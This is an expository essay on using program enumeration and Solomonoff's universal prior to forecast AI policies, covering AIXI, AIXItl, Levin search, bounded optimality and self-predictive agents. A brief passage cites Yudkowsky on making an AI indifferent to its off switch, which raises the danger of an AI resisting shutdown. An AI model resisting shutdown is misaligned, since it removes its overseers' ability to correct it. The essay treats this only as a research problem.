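# Whether enumerating programs gives a usable prior over the policies of advanced AI

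## Programs, policies and the universal prior

An AI system that runs on a digital computer is a program, and a program is a finite string of bits. A simple procedure can list all such strings in order, so every AI that could run on a digital computer is on one infinite list. Some researchers use this list to reason about AI systems that nobody has built yet. They hope to rule out the programs that conflict with what people know about a system, then use the remaining programs to derive a probability for what the system will do next.

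The mathematics behind the idea goes back to the American researcher Ray Solomonoff. In *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Gács and Vitányi (2011) credit him as the first inventor of algorithmic information theory, ahead of Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin. In this theory, an object's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Solomonoff wanted a general method for predicting how a sequence of symbols continues. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter later extended the method to agents, which act as well as predict.

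### Histories, policies and environments

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) models an agent and its surroundings as taking turns. At each step the agent picks an action from a finite set, then receives a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward. The *history* is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action after every possible history, or a probability for each action if the agent may randomise. An *environment* is a rule that gives probabilities for the next percept after every history and action. A percept may depend on the agent's earlier actions but not on its later ones.

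A policy specifies what an agent does in every possible history, including those that never happen, so two policies can agree on all the behavior observed so far and still differ later. The number of policies grows very fast with the number of steps. Over three steps, an agent with two actions and two possible percepts can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different situations, and with two choices in each, there are 2^7 = 128 possible policies. Over ten steps, there are 1,023 situations and 2^1023 possible policies, a number with 308 digits. The total is still finite for any fixed lifetime, as Leike and Hutter point out.

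If there is no last step, the set of possible policies is uncountable, which means that no list, even an infinite one, can include them all. This is true even for agents that ignore their observations and play A or B at each step. Given any list of their policies, we can construct a new policy that plays the opposite of the first policy's action on the first step, the opposite of the second policy's action on the second step, and so on. The new policy differs from every policy on the list in at least one step, so the list is incomplete.

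Programs are different. There are two strings of one bit, four of two bits, eight of three bits, and a list in order of length reaches each string after finitely many steps. Each program computes at most one policy, so the computable policies are countable too, and nearly all policies lie beyond the reach of any program. (The match is not one to one. Anyone can pad a program with code that never affects its output, so each computable policy appears on the list infinitely often.)

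A prior over programs leaves out uncomputable policies. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, objects that a forecaster who considers only computable sources of data makes an assumption about nature that is hard to evaluate. The assumption is much safer when the forecaster is predicting an AI on digital hardware, because that AI is a program by construction. Even if the AI picks its actions at random, a program computes the probabilities. The objection still applies to the environment in which the AI acts.

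### What an algorithm can list

Some programs run forever after certain histories without choosing an action, so they do not define a policy in the full sense. No algorithm can filter out these programs and list all the others.

No algorithm can list exactly the programs that output an action for every history. Sterkenburg gives the standard proof for functions on the natural numbers, and it carries over directly to policies. Suppose an algorithm does list exactly these programs. Number the histories, and let D be a program that, given history n, runs the listing algorithm until the nth program appears, runs that program on history n, and then outputs a different action. Every program on the list outputs an action for every history, so D does too. D must therefore be on the list, say at place d. But then, on history d, D outputs an action different from the one D outputs, which is a contradiction.

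This argument does not apply to the list of all programs. D can be at place d in that list without contradiction, because on history d it starts a copy of itself, which starts another copy, and it never outputs an action. The always-answering programs are countable, so a list of them exists in the set-theoretic sense, but no program can print it. An *effective* enumeration, one that an algorithm can produce, can include every always-answering program only if it also includes some that hang. The programs that hang account for the missing probability discussed below.

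### From a list to a prior

A list of programs doesn't assign them probabilities. Whatever an agent has done so far, the list contains programs that would have done the same, and some of these take action A next while others take action B. Ruling out programs that conflict with the agent's past behavior therefore never determines its next action. A forecaster also needs a prior, which gives each program a weight before any evidence comes in.

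A prior over an infinite list of programs cannot give them all equal weight. If every program gets the same positive weight, however tiny, the weights add up to infinity, and if every program gets zero, they add up to zero. The weights must therefore be unequal, and they must also tend to shrink. At most ten programs can have a weight of 1/10 or more, and at most a thousand can have 1/1,000 or more, so every weight far enough along the list is small. Since only finitely many programs have any given length, sufficiently long programs always get little weight. This is only a weak justification for preferring simple hypotheses, although it is sometimes offered as one. A prior can still favour longer programs over shorter ones up to a length of a million bits, or any other finite length, and start to decline only after that.

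In a report of November 1960, Solomonoff proposed that a sequence whose shortest binary description has n digits should have probability 2^-n. Gács and Vitányi trace the idea to the summer of 1956, when he attended the Dartmouth conference that gave artificial intelligence its name. He suggested to John McCarthy, one of the organisers, that some problems have the form "given the beginning of a sequence, predict its continuation". McCarthy wondered whether, if a machine printed the beginning and then carried on, its continuation would be a reasonable guess.

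The proposal was flawed because its weights could sum to infinity. There are 2^n strings of length n, so if each counts as a description with weight 2^-n, every length adds 1 to the total. Solomonoff first fixed this with an extra factor that shrank as descriptions got longer. A cleaner fix is to consider how a machine reads its program.

If a machine reads its input tape one bit at a time and a fair coin flip sets each bit, the probability that the tape starts with a particular n-bit program is (1/2)^n, or 2^-n. If the programs are also *prefix-free*, meaning that no program is the beginning of another, a tape cannot start with two different programs, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. The total is below 1 if there is a nonzero probability that the tape never spells out a complete program.

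Any collection of programs can be made prefix-free by putting a code for each program's length in front of it. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes one way to do this. For the five-bit string 10110, the length is 101 in binary, which has three digits. The encoding is three ones, a zero, 101, and then the string itself, which gives 111010110110. A reader counts three ones before the first zero, reads the next three bits as the length, five, and stops after five more bits. The encoding takes twelve bits instead of five, but the overhead is proportionally small for long programs.

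The universal prior assumes that each bit of a program is chosen by flipping a fair coin. Gács and Vitányi compare this assumption to Laplace's principle of indifference, which gives alternatives equal probability if nothing distinguishes them. Here, all descriptions of the same length count equally. This equal treatment of code produces a strong preference among behaviours, because behaviour that takes ten more bits to describe starts out about a thousand times less probable. The prior is mathematically sound, but nobody makes an AI by flipping coins, so using the prior to forecast real systems needs a separate justification.

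### A worked example

Suppose a machine has only four programs, each of which makes an agent always play A or always play B, regardless of what it observes. No program is the beginning of another, and their weights add up to 1. The last two columns show the probability of each program after an onlooker has seen one action and after two.

| Program | Behaviour | Prior weight | After A | After A, A |
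|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| 10 | always B | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | A, B, A, B, … | 1/8 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 111 | A, A, then B for ever | 1/8 | 1/6 | 1/5 |

The onlooker updates by Bayes' rule. The first A eliminates program 10, and the three remaining programs have a combined weight of 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 3/4. Dividing each weight by 3/4 gives the fourth column. The second A eliminates the alternating program, leaving two programs with weights 1/2 and 1/8, which normalize to 4/5 and 1/5. These programs output different third actions, so the onlooker expects B with probability 1/5.

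Both surviving programs fit the record perfectly, so the four-to-one ratio between them comes entirely from the prior, which favors "always A" because this machine encodes it in one bit and "A twice, then B" in three. If its designer had swapped the codes 0 and 111, the same evidence would have given B a probability of 4/5.

### The universal prior

Solomonoff's prior replaces the toy machine with a universal one, which can run any program for any other machine. In the notation of Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, the probability that a sequence begins with x is

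M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where ℓ(p) is the length of p and the sum runs over every program p that makes the universal machine print something beginning with x. To avoid double counting, p must stop at the bit that completes x. The probability that y comes next after x is M(xy) divided by M(x), which is the calculation in the table carried out over all programs at once.

Short programs dominate the sum. A program of n bits contributes 2^-n, so M(x) is at least 2^-L, where L is the length in bits of the shortest program for x. Gács and Vitányi cite an upper bound that is nearly as tight. By this measure, predicting from the shortest explanation is therefore much the same as predicting from a weighted mixture of all explanations.

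Solomonoff published the theory in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), which presented four models of prediction and strong heuristic arguments that the last three were equivalent. He wrote in the abstract that "Few rigorous results are presented." Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, made the theory rigorous around 1970. He used *monotone* machines, which read input bits from left to right, may print output at any point, and can never erase it. The bits that a machine has not yet read when it starts to print can serve as coin flips inside the computation, so a random tape yields probabilistic hypotheses as well as deterministic ones.

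The same prior is also a *mixture*, a weighted average of the output distributions that all the machines produce on random input. The input to a universal monotone machine begins with the code of a particular machine, and the rest is that machine's own input. If the input bits are random, the first stretch picks a machine, with probability 2^-n for a code of n bits, and the rest gives that machine random input. Random input to a universal machine and a Bayesian average over a suitable class of hypotheses define the same family of priors, an equivalence Sterkenburg calls a representation theorem.

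Each hypothesis in the suitable class is a *semimeasure*, a probability assignment in which the continuations of a string can have less total probability than the string itself. An ordinary probability distribution splits the probability of x exactly between "x followed by 0" and "x followed by 1". If a machine can print x and then print nothing more, the two continuations add up to less than the probability of x, and the difference is assigned to neither. Levin's semimeasures are also only *lower semicomputable*, which means an algorithm can approach each probability from below with estimates that never decrease, but without showing how far they are from the true value.

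In *The Complexity of Finite Objects*, Zvonkin and Levin proved that the class contains a universal member, which gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other member gives it. The fraction depends on the other member but not on the sequence. They remark that the computable distributions contain no universal member, and give this as one reason for introducing the wider class. Program D posed the same obstacle above, and the solution is again to include the machines that hang.

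Solomonoff welcomed Levin's version, except that its probabilities can sum to less than one. According to Gács and Vitányi, he kept arguing for rescaling them to sum to one. Others have tried to interpret the missing probability, for instance as the chance that the universe ends at that point in the sequence. Sterkenburg is unpersuaded and regards semimeasures mainly as a formal device for getting a universal element. For policies, however, the missing probability is the weight on agents that stop acting at some point.

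Zvonkin and Levin also warned against using such a prior in place of other knowledge. Under their universal measure, the probability that a run of n zeros breaks at the next digit is very roughly 1/n. They denied that 10,000 years of sunrises would therefore make the chance of no sunrise tomorrow about one in 3,650,000. That figure would hold only for someone who knew nothing about the sun except the number of past sunrises. The same caution applies to AI. Developers know how they trained a system and can examine its internals, and a forecast based only on its past actions would leave out most of this knowledge.

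### Dominance and the loss bound

Zvonkin and Levin's property, that the mixture never gives a sequence less than a fixed fraction of what any single hypothesis gives it, now goes by the name of *dominance*. Nearly every guarantee about the universal prior rests on it. Write w for the weight of one hypothesis, μ(x) for the probability it gives to a record x, and ξ(x) for the probability the whole mixture gives to x. Sterkenburg scores forecasters by *log loss*: each prediction costs minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened. With logarithms to base 2, a forecast of 1/2 costs one bit and a forecast of 1/4 costs two. These costs add up over a record to minus the logarithm of the probability of the record as a whole. The proof then takes two lines:

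ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x), because ξ(x) is a sum of non-negative terms and w · μ(x) is one of them.

−log ξ(x) ≤ −log μ(x) − log w, by taking logarithms and reversing signs.

So the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most −log w, where w is the hypothesis's prior weight. For a program with weight 2^-n, the excess is at most n bits. This bound holds over any length of time and on any record, including records that no program in the mixture would have produced.

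In the worked example, suppose the agent actually runs program 111, which has a weight of 1/8, so the onlooker's total loss can be at most three bits. The onlooker gave the first A a probability of 3/4, the second A 5/6, and the B that followed 1/5. The losses are 0.42, 0.26 and 2.32 bits, which add up to exactly three, and the onlooker predicts perfectly from then on. More than three quarters of the loss fell on the single step at which the behaviour changed. The bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs, so a forecaster can look excellent until it fails at the step that matters most.

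Solomonoff used dominance to prove a stronger result for records that come from a computable probability distribution. The expected squared errors in his predictor's probabilities, summed over all steps, have a finite bound that is roughly the complexity of the distribution. Gács and Vitányi illustrate this with a sequence that has the binary digits of π in its even places and coin flips in its odd places. With no advance information about π or the coin, the predictor's probabilities approach 1/2 in the odd places and 1 for the correct digit in the even places.

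How useful these theorems are for forecasting AI systems depends on the length of the relevant program. If the program is three bits long, the guarantee is very strong, because the forecaster's excess loss is at most about three bits. A million-bit program allows an excess loss of a million bits, which is what a forecaster would incur by assigning even odds to a million yes-or-no questions that someone who knew the program would answer correctly with certainty.

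The theorems also give less support to the principle of simplicity than they may seem to, because the two-line proof works for any positive weights, whether or not they favour short programs. Sterkenburg concludes that the predictor's provable reliability comes from dominance, and that it is unclear what Occam's razor, the maxim to prefer simple explanations, adds to it. The weights determine which hypotheses get a small bound and which get a large one. This matters when the record is short, but the theorems give no reason to think that the hypotheses with small bounds are the true ones.

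### AIXI

A predictor only watches. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, combines Solomonoff's prior with decision theory to choose actions. At step k of a lifetime of m steps, AIXI's action is

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, brackets after a "max" or a Σ name what it ranges over, and the last sum runs over the programs q that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, print exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ.

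Each program q in the formula is a complete deterministic environment that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs the agent's next observation and reward. Its weight is 2 to the power of minus its length. The formula counts only programs that reproduce everything AIXI has observed so far, so each new percept rules out the programs that failed to predict it. The formula therefore needs no separate term for learning, and it needs no separate treatment of noisy environments because Hutter regards them as mixtures of deterministic ones.

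The bracket (rₖ + … + rₘ) is the reward still to come. Each Σ over an observation and a reward averages over what the environment might do at that step, and each "max" assumes that AIXI will choose the best action at that step. These averages and choices alternate in time order. A chess program searches ahead in a similar way, but it assumes its opponent will make the move that is worst for it, whereas AIXI averages over the environment's possible responses. The "arg max" at the front returns the first action of the best plan.

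Suppose AIXI has one step left and two environment programs fit its history. The first program, 0, has weight 1/2 and gives a reward of 1 for action A and none for B. The second, 10, has weight 1/4 and gives no reward for A and 3 for B. The weighted reward is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 for A and 1/4 × 3 = 3/4 for B. AIXI therefore chooses B, although the more probable environment rewards only A.

Leike and Hutter define AIXI more generally. They replace the sum over programs with a mixture over all lower semicomputable environments, and define AIXI as a policy that maximises expected reward in that mixture. Hutter presents AIXI as a gold standard for practical programs to approximate. He also acknowledges that, when he wrote, there was still no convincing sense in which it is optimal.

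Hutter's definition of AIXI gives each environment program a weight of 2^-length, which expresses what kind of world the agent should expect to find itself in. It gives policies no prior probability, and the length of the program needed to carry out a policy does not affect AIXI's choice, so AIXI would follow an enormously complex plan for slightly more expected reward. Forecasting what an unknown AI will do requires weights on programs that take in observations and print actions, and Hutter's definition does not provide them.

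## Exhaustive search over programs as a definition of the best agent

AIXI's definition ranks policies by expected reward, with AIXI at the top, but it doesn't assign them probabilities. Nobody can make this comparison in practice. Defenders of the definition value it anyway because it settles what "best agent" means before anyone knows how to build one.

### Solutions that need unlimited computing power

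Computer chess is the standard precedent. In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, hid a human operator. He also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because a player's move does not follow necessarily from the position on the board. *Unbounded analysis*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, contrasts Poe with Claude Shannon, who in 1950 described how a machine could play perfectly by searching every legal continuation to the end of the game. No computer could do this, and 47 years passed before Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but Shannon already knew what a chess program had to compute. The article treats the case of unlimited computing power as a test of whether a researcher understands a problem, since someone who can't solve it with infinite computing power can't solve it with a real computer.

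AIXI passes this test for one kind of agent, a reward maximiser that its environment cannot alter. The article calls Hutter's proposal a watershed, partly because it gave researchers a fully specified agent and let them show precisely that its aims differ from human aims.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommended the same order of work for AI safety in an email that Soares (2016) printed in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. He gave the example of making a powerful AI indifferent to whether anyone presses its off switch, which is one proposed remedy for the danger that holding the switch might pose. In his view, researchers first have to recognise that nobody knows how to do this, then solve the problem with unlimited computing power, and only "much later" find a version that works with the machine learning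 of the day. He expected the useful part of any solution to be simple, and the complicated parts not to carry over to real systems.

A characteristic failure of the method is to simplify away the difficulty. *Unbounded analysis* gives the example of an agent that wants to build a successor with the same goals. With unlimited computing power, the agent could simulate the successor exactly and check everything it would do. But the agent would have to be larger than its successor, and the original question was how an agent could trust a successor more capable than itself.

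### The list of possible minds

Other writers start from the list of candidates and say less about how to rank them. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, argues that if materialism is true, software can accurately simulate human and animal minds. All minds are then programs, and each program corresponds to an integer, so the set of minds is countable. It is also infinite, because anyone could copy a mind whose favourite number is N and change the number to N + 1.

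Yampolskiy proposes to generate all minds by going through the integers in order and keeping those that encode a mind. This check is difficult because, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or all lack it. Yampolskiy suggests a time limit on the check, which makes the procedure workable, but the procedure then misses any mind that the check cannot recognise in time.

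In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky considers only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less. By his count, a claim about all of these minds has 2^1,000,000,000,000 chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. He concludes only that people should resist saying that all minds do something, or that no minds do. *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the same argument with a billion binary design choices, and adds that the argument does not rule out claims about what *most* minds do.

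Each design on the list is a chance for a claim about all AIs to be false, but the number of designs does not determine how likely the claim is to be false. Some claims hold for every design by mathematical necessity, such as the claim that no program can decide for every program whether it halts. Many strings also encode the same behaviour, so a count of strings overstates the variety of minds. The argument works best against the assumption that every AI must share some human trait, because a single counterexample would refute it. The argument gives no reason to expect such counterexamples to be common or that anyone will build one.

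### When the search has a winner

One can find the best agent with a finite lifetime by enumerating policies instead of programs. With two actions, two percepts and three steps, there are only 128 deterministic policies. Anyone who knows the environment can calculate the expected reward of each and pick the best, without considering Turing machines or program length.

For ten steps, there are 2^1023 policies, far too many to try one at a time, but planning backwards from the last step avoids this. The planner finds the best final action after each possible history, then the best ninth action given those final actions, and so on. The histories now have to include actions the agent might have taken instead, so their number grows by a factor of four per step. Ten steps give 349,525 histories in total (1 + 4 + 16 and so on), which a laptop can handle. Over a hundred steps the total is about 5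 × 10^59, too many for any computer, although the search is still finite and the best policy still exists.

Hutter himself points out that such a definition can be of little practical use. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), he considers an ideal agent that knows the map and must find the shortest route through a set of towns. The agent gives the perfect answer immediately, because its definition contains a complete search of the routes. He calls this "solution" unacceptable from a performance perspective.

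An infinite list may have no best member. Suppose an agent can press a button once in its life, and pressing it at step n earns a reward of 1 − 1/n. Waiting one more step always increases the reward slightly, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. The rewards have a *supremum* of 1, meaning policies can get arbitrarily close to 1 but none reaches it.

Discounting later rewards fixes this example. With bounded, discounted rewards and finitely many actions and percepts, some policy is always optimal, but it may not be on the list of programs. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 2^-n for correctly guessing the nth bit of a sequence that no program can compute. A program that stores the first n bits receives at least 1 − 2^-n in total. No program gets every bit right, so every program receives less than 1, and another program with enough bits stored does better. Anyone who defines the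 best agent as the best program on an infinite list therefore has to show that such a program exists.

### AIXItl

Hutter's AIXItl is a version of AIXI that avoids an infinite list of programs by considering only those of at most l bits that take at most t steps of computation per action. There are about 2^l such programs, so if each is given a numerical score, at least one must have the highest score.

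Hutter's first attempt kept AIXI's planning and limited only the environment programs. This made it computable, but he judged it uninteresting in practice. In chess it would beat any brute-force search that ran in time t, but brute-force search plays very badly under a reasonable time limit. He therefore searched over the agents themselves, an approach that already appears in his *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000).

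To choose among agents, AIXItl needs to know how good each one is. The natural measure is the expected future reward if that agent takes over now, computed under the universal prior. Nobody can compute this number, so Hutter requires each program to output two things at every step: an action and a rating. The rating is the program's own estimate of its expected future reward. A program could simply print a huge rating, so he admits only programs that come with a proof that this never happens. The condition is

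wₖ ≤ Vₖ for every step k and every history,

where wₖ is the rating and Vₖ the true expected future reward. Hutter calls a program that satisfies it a *valid approximation*. Ratings may be far too low but never too high.

The algorithm runs as follows.

1. AIXItl generates every string of a chosen length, l_P, and reads each as a possible proof in a fixed logical system. It keeps the programs that some string proves to be valid approximations.
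2. It discards programs longer than l bits.
3. At each step, it runs all the remaining programs on the full history. If a program has not answered after t steps of computation, AIXItl gives it a rating of 0 and an arbitrary action.
4. It takes the action that comes with the highest rating, receives the next percept, and returns to step 3.

Suppose two programs survive the first two stages. One recommends going left, which has an expected future reward of 8, but the program's highest provable rating is 3. The other recommends going right, which has an expected future reward of 5, and its highest provable rating is 4. AIXItl goes right because that action has the better guarantee, even though going left has the higher expected reward.

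Good ratings do exist, because an algorithm can approach the highest achievable value from below. A program can run this algorithm for a fixed time and report the value it has reached, which never exceeds the true optimum. Given enough time, the ratings come arbitrarily close to that optimum, but this does not guarantee that they come close within any practical time.

AIXItl takes on the order of t · 2^l steps of computation to choose each action. For l = 100, about the length of twelve letters of text, there are roughly 1.3 × 10^30 programs. Running them one after another for a microsecond each would take about forty million billion years per action. The initial search through proofs takes on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps, and Hutter expects l_P to be much larger than l, so this preparation takes even more computation than running the agent. Arbital accurately describes AIXItl as AIXI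 for "an impossibly large finite computer".

Hutter proved that AIXItl is "effectively" at least as intelligent as any program within its limits that has a short enough proof of validity. Here "effectively" means that the ranking compares ratings, not the rewards that agents actually earn. A program that acts very well but can't justify its actions with a high rating gets no credit, and neither does a valid program whose validity can't be proved or whose proof is too long. Hutter also worries that AIXItl may follow one program for ten moves and another for the eleventh, since it is usually hard to continue a chess game that a different player began. The ratings also depend on the choice of reference machine, and for some choices AIXItl never takes a meaningful action.

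### Levin search and bounded optimality

Leonid Levin, who put Solomonoff's prior on a rigorous footing, also devised a search over programs that needs no time limit fixed in advance. It works for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as factoring a large number. Levin search runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of n bits a share of about 2^-n of the computing time. It checks each output and stops at the first correct one. If some ten-bit program would find the answer in 1,000 steps, the whole search takes about 2^10 × 1,000 steps, or roughly a million, plus the time for checking. (Some later priors penalise slow programs on the same principle.)

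Yampolskiy calls his procedure for listing minds a variant of Levin search. But it checks the integers one after another, so without its time limit, a single endless check would stall it. Levin search avoids this by never waiting for any one program to finish.

AIXItl also requires a similarly exponential amount of computation, but it can't just use Levin's method because an agent has no quick test for whether an action is the best available. It uses proofs about ratings instead. Hutter regards running all bounded programs as an elementary idea, like monkeys at typewriters, and considers the criterion for choosing among them his real contribution.

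Soares describes a use of Levin search that is closer to forecasting. He proposes running it over an enumeration of Turing machines and revealing each result as it arrives, for instance that machine 37 has just halted with output 1 at time 10^19. A forecaster then has to learn from the early results to predict what later machines will output. He concedes that this is very difficult and that the work he was defending needed strong assumptions to make progress.

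In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian moved the search out of the agent. They criticised the ideal of perfect rationality, under which an agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, because computing that action takes time and the environment can change in the meantime. A program that eventually finds the best chess move might take 10^50 times too long and lose on the clock. They therefore distinguished *computable* behaviour, which some program eventually produces, from *feasible* behaviour, which some program produces on time on a given machine.

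Their alternative, *bounded optimality*, ranks the programs that a particular machine can run:

p_opt = arg max(p) V(p, M, E),

where M is the machine, p ranges over its programs, E is a set of environments with probabilities attached, and V is the expected utility that results from running p on M. Because V covers everything that happens while the program runs, slow thinking lowers a program's score automatically. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 programs, a number with about twenty million digits but still a finite one. At least one of them would play the best tournament chess of which that computer is capable. Russell and Subramanian remarked that they were not yet ready to announce which.

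They could find the best program in simpler cases. One of their illustrations has three decision rules, with expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of two, five and seven seconds. If the deadline is certain to fall at ten seconds, the agent should run the third rule and earn 0.7. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any moment in those ten seconds, the third rule has only a 0.3 probability of finishing in time, so it earns 0.21 on average. The second rule finishes half the time and earns 0.25, which makes it a better choice than the third.

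Under bounded optimality, the designer searches for the best program in advance and the agent just runs it, whereas AIXItl repeats its search at every action. Finding that program can still be infeasible for a rich environment, so Russell and Subramanian defined a weaker, asymptotic form of optimality, modelled on how computer scientists compare algorithms, and constructed programs that achieve it whatever the time pressure.

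### Agents inside their environment

AIXI chooses actions from outside the world it acts on. Its thinking takes no time in that world, and nothing there can damage or rewrite it. Yudkowsky objects that AIXI can't recognise itself in a mirror. According to *Unbounded analysis*, nobody knows how to specify the ideal agent, even with unlimited computing power, once the agent's own actions can destroy it.

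*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) proposes a measure of intelligence for agents whose environment computes them, can modify them, and limits their time and memory. In the 2013 MIRI interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explains that the traditional framework is dualist because the agent's mind lies outside the environment, whereas any AI that people program will be part of the world and run on it. He asks the reader to imagine a realistic environment that contains a block of memory on a computer or robot. A block of n bits has 2^n possible contents, so the list of candidates is again finite.

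Orseau and Ring restate bounded optimality as choosing the best policy an architecture allows, which they read as including policies that modify themselves to save time or memory. In their framework, though, the environment can also change the program, so the best initial program may be one that repairs itself or builds a replacement. This is closer to a real AI's situation, but it makes the ranking harder to use. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, welcomed the framework as a better fit for the real world, but found that an agent that reasons about its own future versions can run into paradoxes. In their logical model, one naive approach permits faulty reasoning that leads the agent to put off an important task for ever.

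### Does the best agent tell us anything about real agents?

In *When does rationality as search have nontrivial implications*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objects to defining rationality this way. Let S be the set of strategies that a real agent could follow, and let R be the rule "find the best strategy in S on the evidence so far, and follow it". R is usually not in S. For example, Solomonoff's predictor averages over computable hypotheses but is itself uncomputable. Similarly, AIXItl picks among programs that take t steps per action but needs about 2^l times as long.

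Anything a designer can use is therefore already part of some program in S. Averaging several models may be a good idea, and so may penalising complicated ones, but a program that does these things is itself a member of S. The ideal rule adds only the part that nobody can run. Nostalgebraist also rejects the reply that good strategies "approximate" the ideal. A strong chess player may choose the same moves as someone who consults every possible player and weights their advice by past results, but does so without consulting anyone.

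The definition of perfect play in chess seems to have suggested a practical method, but it doesn't explain why that method works. Shannon went straight from a perfect but impractical search to one that looks a few moves ahead and counts the pieces. Hutter's brute-force player also cuts the ideal search short, yet it plays badly. The difference depends on facts about chess, such as how well a count of the pieces predicts who will win.

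One commenter replied that practical methods do search over strategies. Neural architecture search, for example, tries a small sample of network designs and uses the results to decide which to try next. Nostalgebraist answered that practice usually comes before the ideal. People used Occam's razor long before Solomonoff, and nobody derived neural networks from Bayesian first principles.

A more technical reply is that Solomonoff's prior is a lower semicomputable semimeasure and so belongs to the class it averages over, which means that R is in S after all. This is correct, but this S is much wider than the set of strategies that a real agent could follow. Another commenter cited versions of AIXI that use a hypothetical oracle to reason about agents like themselves, and that come to play optimally against one another. Nostalgebraist had overlooked these results and accepted that they were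 relevant, but thought that they explain only why such an idealised agent is well designed, not why a real robot is or isn't.

Someone else pointed out that a search can reach the best answer without ever proving that it has. For example, a forecaster who estimates a coin's bias from repeated flips ends up with the right probability without surveying all possible strategies. This is a good defence of ordinary learning methods, but it gives little support to exhaustive search, because the forecaster doesn't need it.

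The objection is strongest when S contains everything feasible, and nostalgebraist accepts that a search over a weaker class can have practical consequences. Russell and Subramanian's three decision rules are such a class. A designer can compare them in a minute and install the best one, and the comparison gives advice that was not obvious beforehand. An ideal defined over all programs is still useful for stating a problem exactly, as Shannon did for chess, but it is much less useful for judging which of two real systems is better designed.

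### Choosing the best policy and forecasting the one developers build

An exhaustive search finds the same highest score in whatever order it tests the candidates, and unlike a forecaster, it doesn't need a probability for any of them. The definition of the best agent would also be a forecast if developers compared every possible policy and installed the best, but anything like AIXItl's search needs more computation than they have. They use training methods that reach a tiny fraction of the candidates, and which ones depends on the data, the architecture and the starting point.

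Even a perfect search would often fail to identify a single best policy. In an environment where every action has exactly one possible result, the agent with three steps and 128 policies meets only three of its seven possible situations, whichever policy it follows. Each policy is therefore one of 2^4 = 16 that act identically in this environment and earn the same reward, so if one of them is best, all 16 are. They differ only in the four situations that never arise, which are the ones a forecaster would ask about if the developers planned to use the agent somewhere new.

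## Agents that hold a universal prior over policies

AIXI forecasts other agents only indirectly, as part of its environment. When AIXI plays chess against another program, every environment program in AIXI's sum contains both the rules of chess and the opponent's code. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) treats groups of agents the same way, with the other agents' policies becoming part of each agent's environment.

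AIXI already favours simple opponents because it gives shorter environment programs more weight. Suppose two programs share 1,000 bits for the rules, and one adds an opponent of 50 bits while the other adds one of 60. The world with the simpler opponent has 2^10, or about a thousand, times the prior probability. But each of AIXI's hypotheses describes a whole world, so it has no separate hypotheses about the agents in it.

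Other researchers have designed agents that hold a prior over policies directly. Their theorems are the best case for modelling an unknown agent with a list of programs, because they assume very little about the agent except that its policy is on the list. Most of them use a mixture of policies:

ζ(a | h) = Σ(π) ω(π | h) · π(a | h),

where π(a | h) is the probability that policy π gives to action a after history h, and ω(π | h) is the current weight of π. Bayes' rule updates the weights after each action, as in the four-program table, except that a policy can now respond to what it observes and choose its actions at random.

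### An agent that predicts itself

AIXI plans its whole future again at every step. Game-playing systems such as DeepMind's MuZero avoid some of this repeated planning by training a network to predict the moves that their search will choose. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to an agent called Self-AIXI, which optimises only its next action. Self-AIXI predicts its own later behaviour with a mixture of policies, and the world's behaviour with AIXI's mixture of environments.

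Let Q(π, ν, h, a) be the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a after history h in environment ν and follows policy π from then on. Self-AIXI chooses

arg max(a) Σ(π) ω(π | h) Σ(ν) w(ν | h) · Q(π, ν, h, a),

where w(ν | h) is the weight of environment ν. AIXI would assume the best possible continuation, whereas Self-AIXI averages over the continuations it expects of itself. It then updates ω on the action it has just taken. Since that action was at least as good as the mixture's average choice, the mixture learns to predict a slightly better agent, and the next choice improves on that. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people plan in this way too, since they make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

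Catt and colleagues prove that, in every environment in the agent's class,

E[V*(h) − V_S(h)] → 0 as the history grows,

where V* is the expected future reward of the best policy under the mixture of environments, which is AIXI, and V_S is Self-AIXI's. The proof requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be in the class it averages over. It also requires a condition called "sensible off-policy": roughly, the agent must not fall much further short of the best policy after the actions it avoids than after the actions it takes.

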